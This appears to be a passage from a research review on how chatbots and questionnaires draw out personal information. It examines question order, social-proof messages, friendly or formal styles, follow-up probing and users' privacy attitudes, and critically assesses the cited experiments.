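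This gap is large, but the form also made it easier to decline. It began with two buttons, one to provide data and one to continue without doing so, and thirty-eight people chose to continue without. The chatbots never offered that choice, so anyone who did not want to answer had to ignore the question, change the subject or say no. A chatbot might have collected much less if it had opened with the same choice, and the form might have collected more without it. The researchers also recruited the form's users separately instead of assigning them at random, and compared them with the two groups in which chatbots had been most successful.

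One of the paper's comparisons is unequal because it uses two different measures. For the chatbots, it reports the share of explicit personal questions that participants answered, which was 84% for the help-first chatbot and 88% for the reciprocal one. For the form, it reports the share of users who completed every field, which was 6%. Someone who filled in 13 of the 14 fields would count as a failure by the form's measure and a near-perfect success by the chatbots'. Still, the result supports the idea that people find it harder to pass over a question in conversation than to leave a box empty.

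### What paid participants can show

The trial is probably better evidence of the differences between styles than of how many ordinary users would object. Everyone in it had completed at least 500 previous tasks on Prolific with an approval rate of 98% or more, so they were used to following a study's instructions. Unlike the payroll manager, who lost nothing by closing the window, they would also have lost $4 by leaving.

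The results don't include people who left the chat early. During early tests, some people chatted for several rounds and left without filling in the questionnaire, so the researchers added a pop-up reminder. They also excluded 30 people from the final sample because they had interacted too little with the chatbot. Some of these people may have been careless, but others may have been put off by its questions. If so, 33.6% is an underestimate for the direct style. But few commercial chatbots ask for personal details at every turn, so the figure is a poor guide to how often people feel uncomfortable in everyday use.

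The study is also limited by its three models, which all date from around 2024. Two were small enough to run on modest hardware, and the smaller Mistral model often asked for personal details in the first two or three exchanges and then seemed to forget about it. Zhan and colleagues found that their chosen models responded to sample messages much as GPT-4 did, but they did not test GPT-4 on people. Newer chatbots are much better at following a conversation and may make fewer abrupt or irrelevant requests. That would remove some of the triggers for unease, but the questions would be just as risky. In the trial, the largest model held the most natural conversations and collected the most data.

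Each participant also had only one conversation, so the study cannot show whether people would get used to a chatbot's questions over several weeks or become warier as they noticed how much it knew. The participants also knew that a university was running the study, which may have made them more trusting than they would be with an unknown company.

### Discomfort is not the same as anxiety

Almost all of this evidence concerns discomfort, meaning that people dislike a question or feel it is out of place. Anxiety is a state of worry or tension that can begin before a question arrives and continue after the conversation ends. Zhan and colleagues measured perceived risk and trust, and collected comments, but did not use an anxiety scale. Gumusel and colleagues relied on interviews and transcripts. Shi and colleagues asked people how they would feel in hypothetical scenarios, and imagined discomfort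 may be stronger or weaker than what people feel in practice.

In these studies, the nearest thing to anxiety is worry about what might happen next. The man who asked BlenderBot about a raise feared that it would contact his boss. Another of the 2023 volunteers became more anxious about his information after receiving a creepy text message. In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025), a participant was uneasy about giving personal or invasive information because a person might eventually forget it but "a chatbot will never forget". These people were troubled less by how a question was worded than by where the answer might go, and a gentler manner would not change where it goes.

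Newer studies come close to measuring anxiety without quite doing so:

- *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) had people rate their comfort with what an LLM could infer about them from past conversations. Intrusiveness and surprise each predicted lower comfort. Average comfort was 4.82 for inferences that scored lowest on both, but 1.74 for those that were both intrusive and surprising. This fits the complaints about abrupt questions, although the participants were reacting to conclusions about themselves and not to being asked.
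- *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) did measure stress before and after a conversation, and it fell slightly. But the chatbot's purpose was to help people think differently about a stressful situation, so the result cannot show what its questions did on their own.
- *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) asked users of companion chatbots whether they felt less nervous sharing personal information with one. The item belongs to a seven-item scale of self-disclosure, alongside statements about shyness and embarrassment, and asks about chatbots in general instead of any particular question.

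A chatbot may make some people less anxious than a human interviewer would. One user of the dementia chatbot liked "not having the pressure of answering questions with a person". Zhang and colleagues found that their students also felt less social pressure, though they gave less detail. Yet being questioned by an AI reminded several of the students of job interviews, where someone judges the replies, even though the researchers had never mentioned hiring and had told them there were no right answers.

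To find out whether personal questions cause anxiety, researchers would need to give people the same conversation with and without those questions, and measure tension before, during and some time afterwards. They would also need to include people who risk something by answering, such as someone whose right to stay in a country depends on the employer they are asked to name. These people have much more reason to worry than a volunteer paid $4 to chat about hobbies.

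## Do personal questions go down better when the mild ones come first?

Social penetration theory predicts that people will disclose more if the questions start mild and gradually become more personal. One experiment with computers and a 2026 questionnaire study support this prediction, though in the latter, starting with mild questions gained less than one extra answer in 18. A series of survey experiments contradicts it. Zhan and colleagues varied how their chatbots asked for personal details, but not the order of the questions.

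### Two opposite findings

Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, studied how a computer could get consumers to reveal intimate information. She found in her first experiment that it helped to start with easy questions and work up to difficult ones. It also helped if the computer first "disclosed" something about itself. *Disclosure Decisions* (Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which the computer said it could run at up to 266 MHz but rarely reached its full potential because most people never needed such speeds. It then asked, "What has been your biggest disappointment in life?"

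A processor speed isn't private, but by disclosing it the computer followed a pattern from human conversation, in which one person's small disclosure invites another's. The effect of question order is also usually explained by how people talk to each other, since someone who has already answered several easy questions is readier for a hard one. Moon's second experiment suggested that intimate exchanges of this kind could also change how consumers behaved in later interactions.

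Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2011), in *The Impact of Relative Standards on the Propensity to Disclose*, found the reverse. They varied the order of survey questions about sensitive behaviour, and respondents were more likely to make admissions when the most intrusive questions came first than when the questions grew more intrusive (Study 2a).

Their explanation is that people have no fixed sense of how private a question is, so they judge it against the questions they have already seen. A question about faking a sick day might seem nosy after one about favourite biscuits, but harmless after one about sexual fantasies. Study 2b supported this: the order changed how intrusive people judged the questions to be. The effect of order also changed when respondents first considered the relative intrusiveness of a different set of questions (Study 2d), as expected if people were making comparisons.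 Raising privacy concerns at the outset altered the effect too (Study 2c).

Themistocleous and colleagues call this a foot-in-the-door effect, but that term normally means getting someone to agree to a small request so that they will agree to a larger one later, which would fit Moon's order better. Starting with the most intrusive question is more like opening a negotiation with an outrageous price.

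Other research suggests that such comparisons affect real decisions. Adjerid, Peer and Acquisti (2018), in *Beyond the Privacy Paradox*, compared the effects of objective risk and relative risk, which is risk judged against a reference point. Relative risk mattered more in actual choices than in hypothetical ones, and objective risk mattered less. People asked to imagine a series of questions may therefore underestimate how much the order would affect them.

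### Eighteen questions in 27 versions

Themistocleous and colleagues tested both orders in one experiment. They first had 122 people in the UK rate the invasiveness of 18 questions on a 10-point scale. The questions covered topics such as foreign travel, drug use, medical conditions and number of sexual partners. Another 1,276 people were then asked all 18 in an online questionnaire from a fictional company called DataACC. Each question had an option not to disclose, and the researchers scored each person by the percentage of questions answered.

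The researchers combined three question orders with two other attempts to influence disclosure, which made 27 versions of the questionnaire, with about 47 people in each. One of those attempts was a message giving an invented figure for how many earlier respondents had disclosed the information. Some people read that about 90% or more had, others read that only about 40% had, and the rest saw no message.

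The other was a statement before each question. Before asking how often people went abroad, for example, DataACC justified the question to some of them by saying it wanted to send them travel offers. It told others that it operated in 17 countries, which fit the fictional scenario but gave no reason for asking. The rest saw only the question.

| What the questionnaire did | Questions answered | Average number skipped, out of 18 |
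|---|---|---|
| **Order** | | |
| Least invasive first | 93.9% | 1.1 |
| Random | 91.4% | 1.5 |
| Most invasive first | 89.8% | 1.8 |
| **Message about other people** | | |
| Nearly all disclosed this | 94.0% | 1.1 |
| No message | 91.8% | 1.5 |
| Most withheld this | 89.4% | 1.9 |
| **Statement before the question** | | |
| Reason for asking | 93.3% | 1.2 |
| Irrelevant fact | 90.9% | 1.6 |
| No statement | 91.0% (corrected) | 1.6 |

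The article gives the last percentage as 91.95, which is almost certainly a misprint for 90.95. The three comparisons cover the same 1,276 people, so each must produce the same overall average. The comparisons of orders and of messages both average 91.7%, and the comparison of statements matches them only with the lower figure, which also fits the article's significance tests. The article suggests that irrelevant facts did worse than saying nothing, perhaps by making people suspicious, but with the corrected figure they made no difference.

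Starting with the least invasive questions produced about 0.7 more answers per person than starting with the most invasive ones. The gain is small, but people answered so many questions in every version that there was little room for a larger one. The effect looks more important when measured by refusals, since people skipped 40% fewer questions. Starting with the most invasive questions did not differ significantly from a random order, so there was no sign of the advantage that Acquisti and colleagues found.

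The messages about other people made slightly more difference than the order. Reading that most people had withheld something made respondents withhold it too, and this was the only technique that clearly backfired. Reading that nearly everyone had disclosed something made respondents disclose more, although the gain over no message narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.066). Acquisti and colleagues had found similar herding in their surveys, and reported that information about other people affected how uncomfortable respondents felt about disclosing, but not how they interpreted the questions. A chatbot's designer would have to report real figures to use such messages honestly, and those might discourage disclosure if many users had declined to answer.

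Giving a reason raised the share of questions answered by 2.3 percentage points, or about 0.4 of a question, though the evidence for this gain is borderline (p = 0.05). Some of the reasons were far from reassuring. *Examining the Factors That Influence the Voluntary Disclosure of Information by Consumers* (Themistocleous, 2016) reports that DataACC justified a question about downloading songs illegally by saying that it wanted to study people's preferences "for profiling purposes". Explaining how the answer would help the respondent might have worked better.

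The irrelevant facts resemble what Moon's computer said about itself. Before the question about illegal downloads, for example, DataACC told some people that it had named its central computer after the one in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Such remarks did not help as Moon's did, perhaps because her computer's wasted potential led naturally to a question about disappointment, while the film reference had nothing to do with stealing music. Respondents may also have reacted differently to a company than to a computer that talked about itself.

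The 2016 work is a PhD thesis that the credit-reference company Experian funded. It appears to describe the same experiment as the article, so the data are about ten years old. According to the thesis, participants came from promotional emails as well as Prolific and could win shopping vouchers in a lottery, but the article mentions only Prolific and a rate of £8 an hour.

### Do the techniques reinforce each other?

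People answered 96.3% of the questions when the mild ones came first, each question came with a reason, and a message said that nearly everyone had disclosed the information. That was significantly more than with the mild-first order alone (92.1%) or the reasons alone (90.2%), but not significantly more than with the message alone (95.2%). The message alone left only 4.8% of the questions unanswered, so the order and the reasons could not have added much.

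Themistocleous and colleagues also conclude that reasons work best when the mild questions come first. Among people who received reasons but no message about others, those who started with the mild questions answered 95.2% of the questions, compared with 91.8% for those who started with the invasive ones. The article reports this gap as highly significant (p = 0.006), but its test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.11. The confidence interval for the gap is −0.8 to 7.5 points, so the data are compatible with no difference.

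Reasons and order reinforce each other only if the order matters more when people receive reasons. The 3.4-point gap between the two orders among people given reasons, even if real, is slightly smaller than the 4.1-point gap in the experiment as a whole. A designer can reasonably treat giving reasons and starting with mild questions as separate small improvements.

### Why the studies might disagree

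The most likely explanation is that Acquisti and colleagues counted admissions, whereas Themistocleous and colleagues counted any answer, including "no". In the 2026 study, someone who falsely denied downloading music illegally would therefore count as having disclosed the information, even though they had admitted nothing.

Both results could therefore be true of the same people. Suppose researchers ask two groups of 100 about illegal downloads, and 60 people in each group have done it. In the group that started with mild questions, 95 answer and 35 of them say yes. In the group that started with intrusive questions, 90 answer and 45 say yes. Starting with mild questions looks better if the researchers count answers, but worse if they count admissions. If everyone who declined to answer had downloaded illegally, 20 people in the first group lied, compared with five in the second.

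These numbers are invented, and DataACC's respondents had less reason to lie, because the researchers promised them anonymity and asked them to decline uncomfortable questions rather than answer falsely. But the example shows how lies can make one order of questions look better than it is, much as they did for the direct and help-first chatbots in Zhan and colleagues' trial.

The subject of the questions may also matter. Asking about someone's biggest disappointment calls for a story, and people may need to warm up before telling one. Admitting to an offence in a survey takes only a click, and the main obstacle is fear of how it will look. That fear might shrink if the previous question was about something worse. This would explain why Moon's findings differ from those of Acquisti and colleagues, but it explains the 2026 study less well, because its questions included both intimate facts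 and misconduct.

Privacy concerns probably explain part of the difference. Acquisti and colleagues' order effect changed when they primed such concerns at the start. Similarly, John, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2011) found in *Strangers on a Plane* that other survey features that changed how sensitive the questions seemed had less effect on disclosure once people were thinking about privacy. DataACC's respondents had good reason to think about privacy, because the questionnaire introduced the company as an organisation that mainly acquires personal information and told them what to do if they felt uneasy.

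That could explain why starting with intrusive questions lost its advantage, but not why it did worse than starting mildly. Themistocleous and colleagues suggest that refusals carry over to later questions. Someone who is asked about sexual partners first may decline to answer, come to dislike the whole questionnaire, and then decline even mild questions, such as those about holidays. If so, much of the benefit of starting mildly is that people answer the mild questions before anything has put them off.

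The article's main analysis cannot test this, because it uses each person's total. Its abstract says that invasive questions "asked later in the questionnaire maximize divulgence", which is easily misread to mean that more people answered the invasive ones. Comparing refusals of each question in each order would show which explanation is right. The order should mainly affect the mild questions if refusing one question makes people more likely to refuse the next, and the invasive questions if answering mild ones first makes people more willing to continue.

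The effect of order could also depend on what respondents know about the questions ahead. A person who can read the whole list beforehand can compare each question with all the others, so the order should matter less. DataACC told people there would be 18 questions, but not what they would be about. A chatbot's user usually knows neither the number nor the topics. She can judge a question only against the conversation so far, which should make comparisons with earlier questions more powerful. But if the chatbot opens with its most intrusive question, she can't tell that the rest will be milder, and may leave before reaching them.

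Surveys miss some of that damage. The 2026 study excluded 139 of its 1,415 recruits because they did not finish or took too long. Anyone who gave up at the first question would be among them, so the 89.8% figure for starting with the most invasive questions may be too favourable.

These experiments all took their questions from fixed lists, so the next question did not depend on the last answer. A chatbot's follow-up questions do depend on earlier answers, which rules out some orders. The payroll manager's chatbot could not sensibly have asked "Which office?" before she had said that she worked for a company. But it could have asked about numbness or sleep before asking about her employer, and the experiments are most useful for choices like that. On balance they favour starting with mild questions, because a chatbot needs people to stay in the conversation and seldom needs them to confess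 to anything.

### Disclosing more without feeling better

All three groups of researchers measured disclosure, but an order that draws out more information is not necessarily less intrusive. Participants in the Themistocleous thesis answered about 92% of the questions, but many reported discomfort at being asked to disclose the information. Their most common rating was 5 on a 7-point scale, and the average was 3.6. They could decline any question that made them uncomfortable, but evidently did not always do so.

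The thesis also contains a hint that starting with mild questions made the whole request seem less of an imposition. After the questionnaire, participants named the payment they would want for disclosing everything. Once extreme answers such as 19 billion were removed, those who had started with mild questions asked for £68 on average, compared with £107 for both of the other orders. But the amounts varied widely within every group, and people named their price after giving away most of the information. A lower price could mean that the questions had felt less intrusive, or that after answering so many, people thought the remaining facts less worth protecting.

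Acquisti and colleagues come closest to measuring unease, because they asked participants in Study 2b how intrusive the questions were. But answering a later question that seems milder by comparison still reveals just as much. Starting with the most intrusive question at least lets people see the worst before they have given anything away, when they can easily leave.

Gradual escalation gives users no such warning. If the chatbot had begun by asking for the payroll manager's job, company and office all at once, she might well have refused, and the operator would have learned nothing. Instead it asked for one fact at a time, each question going only a little further than the last, and she had named her employer before she decided to stop. She would probably have said no if it had asked at the start whether it could know where she worked.

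## How do trust and a friendly manner change what people disclose?

The payroll manager's chatbot asked its questions flatly. If it had first sympathised, saying that eight hours in a chair is hard on anyone's back, and had thanked her for each answer, she might have named her real office. The questions, their order and the company storing her answers would still have been the same.

A friendly manner can encourage disclosure by making it feel less risky, because people tend to expect that someone who sounds kind will also treat their information with care. It can also make the exchange feel social, so that ignoring a question seems rude. Researchers call this feeling of being with somebody "social presence". It fits the "computers are social actors" theory, which holds that people apply to machines the social rules they use with each other.

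Ratings can help show whether people answered because they felt safe or out of politeness, since someone who was only being polite may still resent the question.

Most experiments on manner predate LLM chatbots or used fixed scripts. They are useful for comparing styles, but a modern chatbot can stay friendly for much longer and adapt its manner to each user.

### Judging a friendly chatbot's data sharing

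Sannon and colleagues (2020), in *I Just Shared Your Responses*, tested whether a chatbot's friendliness affects how people judge what it does with their answers. Their experiment, with 385 people, combined three levels of sociability with three data practices: sharing the answers with nobody, with the chatbot's own company, or with advertisers. People objected most to sharing with advertisers, and objected no more to sharing with the company than to no sharing at all. They also judged sharing less harshly when the most sociable chatbot did it.

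Friendliness changed how people judged the sharing, but an advertiser who learns where the payroll manager works can use that fact in the same ways however friendly the chatbot was. In the terms of communication privacy management, a likeable co-owner of information can break the rules for sharing it and cause less turbulence.

A chatbot's manner can also make people feel more at risk. In *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023) had 169 people talk to a chatbot about flossing over three weeks. One version never mentioned what the person had said in earlier weeks, one paraphrased it, and one quoted it word for word. People found the paraphrasing and quoting versions more intelligent and engaging, but the quoting version also raised privacy concerns. The researchers had everyone's answers on record whichever version they used,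 so the quotations mainly reminded people of that record, which a paraphrase makes less obvious.

### Giving an email address in conversation

Shopping websites often ask for an email address while helping a visitor choose a product. In *From web forms to chatbots*, Adam and Benlian (2023) tested whether more visitors would give one if the site made its requests in a conversation instead of a static form, or if it first offered some information to invite something in return, as Moon's computer did by talking about itself. They ran a randomised field experiment with 386 people and a follow-up online experiment with 182.

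Both techniques increased disclosure, separately and in combination. Adam and Benlian also found evidence that the techniques worked through both social presence and privacy concerns. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect, because researchers can randomly assign the chatbot's style but not how people feel about it. Still, the study measured whether people disclosed an identifying detail, while many others only ask what people would be willing to say.

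People do not always disclose more in a conversation. In *Taking the Chat out of Chatbot?*, Sachdeva, Kim and Dennis (2024) compared chatbots with web forms for collecting customer reviews and found that customers gave the chatbots shorter, lower-quality reviews. The chatbots may have seemed more efficient, but they made no discernible difference to satisfaction.

The two results are compatible if a conversation mostly helps with requests that take little effort. An email address takes a few seconds to type, and giving it is an easy way to be polite. A good review takes thought, and users may feel that a line or two is enough in a chat window. If so, a conversational manner is better suited to collecting identifying details, such as for a marketing list, than to collecting opinions for survey research.

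### Human faces and human phrasing

A designer can also make a chatbot seem friendlier by giving it a face. In *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?*, Stock, Schlögl and Groth (2023) randomly assigned 178 people in and around the German-speaking countries to chatbots that asked identical questions. Sixty people saw a slightly stylised photo of a woman, 66 saw a drawing of a robot, and 52 saw no picture. The researchers expected the woman's face to make people disclose less, as human faces had in several earlier studies.

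Of the four open questions, only "What are you most scared of?" produced a clear difference. People wrote more and revealed more in their answers when the chatbot was pictured as a woman than when it was pictured as a robot or left blank. The pictures made no detectable difference to what people said about their friends, their looks or a person they loved. Ten people in the robot group left a question empty or dodged it, compared with six in each of the other groups, but that gap is too small to mean much.

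Answers to one of the closed questions suggest a drawback. People who saw the woman claimed to have offered their seat to strangers more often than people who saw no picture. This could be chance, given the number of comparisons, or the face may have made people want to look good. If so, a chatbot with a face might get fuller answers about fear but less honest ones about behaviour.

A chatbot's wording seems to affect what people disclose more reliably than its appearance does. Chen, Li and Ham (2024), in *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues*, showed 248 people in China a video of someone asking a chatbot about insomnia. The chatbot looked like either a cartoon person or a robot, and it spoke either naturally or mechanically ("Please enter a question"). Viewers imagined themselves as the user, then rated how willing they would be to tell the chatbot ten kinds of personal information,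 from their taste in music to their longest relationship.

People were more willing to disclose when the chatbot spoke naturally ("You're welcome") than when it spoke mechanically ("Conversation closed"), partly because the natural style made them feel that their information was secure. The video gave them no grounds for that feeling, since a chatbot's style doesn't show how carefully it stores data. People were also more willing to disclose when the chatbot's appearance matched its style. They were less willing with a cartoon person that talked like a machine, probably because its face had led them to expect better conversation.

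The scripts differed in more than friendliness, however. When the natural chatbot asked what the problem was, it added that it would provide "targeted advice", while the mechanical one offered nothing in return. Some of the extra willingness may have come from the promise of help.

Chen and colleagues also list 14 earlier studies of human-like features and disclosure, with conflicting results. In one, on a health website, human-like pictures made people more self-conscious and less forthcoming, while human-like language had the opposite effect. Any effects may be small. According to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, the study's researchers said its effects "aren't dramatic in magnitude" and warned that people judge a chatbot as less friendly or trustworthy if it seems human but disappoints them.

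### When a formal style works better

A chatbot can be friendly without being casual. *Does Chatbot Language Formality Affect Users' Self-Disclosure?* (Cox and Ooi, 2022) compared casual and formal chatbots in two experiments. In the first, 187 people imagined a chatbot helping them find life insurance and asking for their income, credit score or medical history. When it asked for their medical history, people considered the formal style more competent and appropriate.

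In the second, 156 people actually discussed their flossing with a chatbot. Those who did not floss every day gave the formal version answers that were more specific and easier for a health adviser to act on. A brisk, professional tone may have suited them because they had something to admit.

Cox (2024) points out in *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* that other studies, which seemed to favour a casual style, compared casual conversation with the terse wording of a standard questionnaire. Those studies showed that conversation could improve answers, but they didn't test a formal conversation. The setting also matters. Cox cites users who found an HIV chatbot too stiff, others who thought a financial chatbot was not serious enough, and job applicants who confided more in a serious, assertive interviewer than in a warm, cheerful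 one.

These results fit contextual integrity, since people expect a certain tone from whoever usually asks a question. "Heya, any heart trouble?" sounds wrong coming from an insurer. The payroll manager might have liked sympathy in a conversation about her back, but a formal chatbot could have seemed more like a clinic, whose questions people are used to answering. Formality, like friendliness, can therefore make disclosure feel less risky, and it is no better evidence that the data are safe.

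### What users fear and what they share

Surveys of LLM chatbot users show plenty of distrust. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, asked 267 US users how comfortable they were sharing personal information with chatbots. The average answer was 2.18 on a scale from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 5, and 61% were uncomfortable or very uncomfortable. Their confidence that chatbots handle personal data securely and responsibly was even lower, averaging 1.98. The researchers recruited through social media and acquaintances, and six in ten participants were under 35, so the figures may not hold for Americans in general.

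In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) asked 211 UK users how willing they would be to share 12 kinds of information with a chatbot, some of them similar to the categories in the US survey.

| Kind of information | UK users "not at all willing" to share it | US users hesitant to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Banking details (UK), credit card number (US) | 93.4% | 94.8% |
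| Contact details (UK), phone number (US) | 65.9% | 82.8% |
| Health and medical history | 20.9% | 70.0% |
| Religion or politics (UK), religion only (US) | 16.6% | 18.7% |
| Sexual orientation | 14.2% | 18.7% |

The large difference is in health. UK respondents were told to assume that the information was relevant to their request to the chatbot, but US respondents were not. A medical history is obviously useful in a conversation about symptoms, whereas few conversations require a credit card number. Relevance is probably not the whole explanation, because "hesitant" is milder than "not at all willing", and Americans may have more reason to worry about what an insurer could learn.

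UK respondents were more guarded about work than about health. 47.9% were not at all willing to share work content, more than twice the share who refused to discuss their medical history. Work content includes documents that belong to an employer, so people who refused to share it might still give their job titles.

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, a 2025 survey of 300 US ChatGPT users, found that most considered their chatbot conversations sensitive. In these conversations, 47.0% had discussed health or wellness, 35.3% personal finances and 26.7% their mental health. On average, they doubted that their conversations would stay private.

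The same survey tested what would make it acceptable to pass those conversations on. Each person judged 30 short scenarios that varied seven factors, including who received the conversations, why, and what they were about. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* found that only three factors mattered: consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details. People found sharing no more acceptable when the recipient was a hospital rather than a big technology company, or when the purpose was research rather than advertising.

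Three safeguards made the collection of conversations only slightly more acceptable. On a 100-point scale, acceptability fell by about four points when the collection was concealed instead of done with consent, by two when personal details were left in, and by one when the conversations were not anonymised. Even with all three safeguards, the predicted rating was only about 41, on the disapproving side of the midpoint. Telling people about the collection was about as acceptable as asking their permission.

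This result fits poorly with the theory of contextual integrity, which predicts that the recipient should matter, as it did for Sannon and colleagues. Participants read 30 scenarios in which seven details changed, so they may have stopped noticing some of the details. They may also object to anyone reading their conversations, in which case the hospital's good reputation would make no difference.

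### A fair trade or a misjudged risk?

Researchers call the combination of worry and openness the privacy paradox, but some of this behavior isn't paradoxical. In the 2025 survey, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive and 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, so at least 29% did both. Patients also routinely tell doctors things they consider sensitive. It is harder to explain why people confide in a service that they expect to mishandle what they say.

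One explanation is that people knowingly accept some risk in exchange for useful answers. Six people in the UK survey said that chatbots gave less relevant replies when they left out personal details, and one complained that the replies were "too generic". But most people in the 2025 survey were unwilling to let a chatbot read their email, even in exchange for a subscription worth $200 a month, although they would have given it their chatbot history. Someone who answers questions about back pain but withholds her bank details is exercising some judgement.

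The other explanation is that people misjudge the risk. Malki and colleagues found that 36% thought opting out of having their chats used for training would also remove what the model had already learned from them, which it does not. When asked whether a chatbot company's staff might read a user's chats, 91.0% said it was possible, but only 39.8% had considered it before. Wang and colleagues showed that people also overlook what an LLM can infer from ordinary remarks, especially about their work.

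*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) tested a panel that pointed out sensitive details in people's messages to ChatGPT and helped them delete, falsify or generalise these. The panel made people more aware of privacy and encouraged them to protect themselves. A reminder should make little difference to people who have already weighed the risk, so this result supports the explanation that users had not done so. It isn't conclusive, because the panel also made protection easier. Some people may have understood the risk all along but found it too much trouble to reword their messages.

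Low use of privacy settings is hard to interpret. Only 7.1% of the UK users had opted out of training, but fewer than a third knew that they could, and training was the practice that worried them least. For most of them, then, doing nothing was consistent with what they knew and what worried them. A few had given up on protecting their data, like the participant who said that people who avoid chatbots are "still hoovered up as a data point".

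The experiments on manner help to decide between the two explanations. People judged a sociable chatbot's data sharing more leniently, and felt that their information was safer with a chatbot that spoke naturally. Tone alters neither the help nor the risk, so it should not have affected people who were only trading information for help. People seem to trade sensibly when they can see what is at stake, as with a card number or a question unrelated to their problem. But they go partly by how the chatbot sounds when they can't see how their information will be stored, shared later or used to infer other things about them.

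### The case for a chatbot that people can confide in

People who disclose more to a friendly chatbot are not necessarily making a mistake. For some, a kind reply is valuable in itself and may be the main thing they came for. Someone who is lonely or ashamed benefits from telling a chatbot about it, even if the advice is ordinary.

People may also tell a chatbot things they cannot bring themselves to tell a person. Stock and colleagues cite several studies in which people disclosed more to a chatbot than to a human. The usual explanation is that people don't feel judged by a chatbot. Disclosure can reduce stress and anxiety, and a chatbot is available at night to people whom cost or stigma keeps away from therapy. One study that Chen and colleagues cite found that emotional disclosure helped people equally whether they believed they were talking to a chatbot or a person.

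This is a reason for chatbots to be tactful and to avoid making people feel judged, which is not quite the same as being warm. The people who flossed irregularly gave better answers to the formal chatbot. A smiling face or a chatty persona might even make embarrassed people feel that someone is watching them, which they had been glad to avoid.

People's comfort in talking to a machine can also rest on a mistake. Cox describes a study in which people disclosed more to a chatbot than to a human because they believed that machines handle information more securely. But the chatbot's operator can keep every word, and its staff may be able to read it. A considerate manner also removes the unease that might have made a user stop or lie, as seems to have happened with the reciprocal chatbot in Zhan and colleagues' trial. An operator with bad intentions would then have more reliable information to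 use.

For the payroll manager, a chatbot's gentle manner could have good and bad effects in the same conversation. Back pain combined with new trouble controlling the bladder can signal a spinal emergency, so a health chatbot has to ask about it, though many people would rather not say. A gentle manner could help her answer and get to hospital in time, but it would also make it easier for her to answer the question "Which office?"

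## How many follow-up questions will people accept?

People evidently have no fixed limit on how many follow-up questions they will accept. Their patience depends on how much work each question takes and whether it seems to serve a purpose. The payroll manager's chatbot asked only two follow-up questions, and the second led her to lie. But volunteers in one experiment typed an average of 20 replies to a chatbot's follow-ups, though they could have stopped at any time, and two patients at a memory clinic kept answering for more than an hour.

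### Why interviewers probe

Survey researchers probe because first answers are often too vague to use. Someone who gives their job as "contractor" may fit kitchens or write software, and nobody can ask which once the survey is over. *AInterviewer* (2026), a paper on a platform for AI-led interviews, recommends probes that help people develop their own answers and are always relevant to what they said. Asking the payroll manager "Which company?" does badly by that standard because, although the question follows from her job title, it doesn't help her say more about her back.

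Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, distinguish elaboration, relevance and confirmation probes. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* uses four other types, taken from a framework for human interviewers. Most of the examples below are replies to someone who said, "I manage payroll, and the end of the month is stressful." The relevance probe is a reply to someone who answered "35 hours a week" when asked about their job.

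| Type of probe | What it asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | More detail | "Could you tell me more about your payroll work?" |
| Relevance | An answer that fits the question | "I meant the kind of work you do. What is your job?" |
| Confirmation | A check on the chatbot's interpretation | "So you do office and administrative work. Is that correct?" |
| Descriptive | What happens, and how it feels | "What is the office like at the end of the month?" |
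| Idiographic | One particular occasion | "Can you tell me about a recent month that went badly?" |
| Clarifying | The meaning of a word or phrase | "What do you mean by 'stressful'?" |
| Explanatory | Reasons | "Why do you think it gets so stressful?" |

The types overlap, since asking for a recent example is also asking for more detail. None is intrusive in itself. "Which office?" and "Which payroll software do you use?" are both elaboration probes.

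### One follow-up for each question

In July 2024, Barari and colleagues at NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed American adults in a chat window. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the survey and stopped when 601 people had completed each version, 1,803 in all. The chatbot asked about the country's most important problem, the state of the economy, where people got their news and, if they had a job, what kind of work they did.

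One group got no follow-up questions. In the confirmation group, the chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked whether it had chosen correctly. In the elaboration group, it could ask for more detail or a more relevant answer. Earlier research had suggested that too many follow-ups make people stop answering, so the researchers allowed at most one per question.

Of the 367 people in the elaboration group who described their job, the chatbot asked 361 (98%) to elaborate, gave five a relevance probe and gave one neither. When one person typed "Contractor", it asked what type of contracting work they did.

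Probing made answers to the questions about national problems and the economy more specific and more likely to include reasons. The coders, who did not know which version each person had seen, found no change on their other criteria, such as relevance and completeness. People also used a wider range of words after a probe, but mostly words that other respondents had used too, so the extra text may have added less to the survey than its length suggests. Answers about jobs could not be compared in the same way because people in the group without probes picked theirs from a list of 23 categories.

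| | No probes | Confirmation probes | Elaboration or relevance probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the survey | 601 | 601 | 601 |
| Dropped out | 43 (6.7%) | 64 (9.6%) | 88 (12.8%) |
| Average length | 3.1 minutes | 4.1 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Ratings of the experience | – | No detectable change | Slightly worse |

The article's main text puts the 88 drop-outs in the confirmation group, but its appendix lists them under elaboration and relevance probes, as in the table. The appendix is almost certainly right, because the article reports that confirmation probes did not detectably increase drop-out, and its breakdown by device covers 663 people in the confirmation group, close to the 665 that the appendix implies.

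Some of the extra time and drop-out probably comes from typing. People who got no probes chose their view of the economy, their news source and their job from lists, while the other groups had to type theirs. The opening question, about the country's most important problem, gives a fairer comparison because everyone had to type an answer. Adding an elaboration probe to that question raised drop-out by two or three percentage points.

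Later follow-up questions, including the one about work, caused no detectable further loss of respondents. Barari and colleagues suggest that people got used to follow-ups, or that the first one had already driven away those who wouldn't tolerate them. If the second explanation is right, the people who reached the survey's later questions were unusually tolerant.

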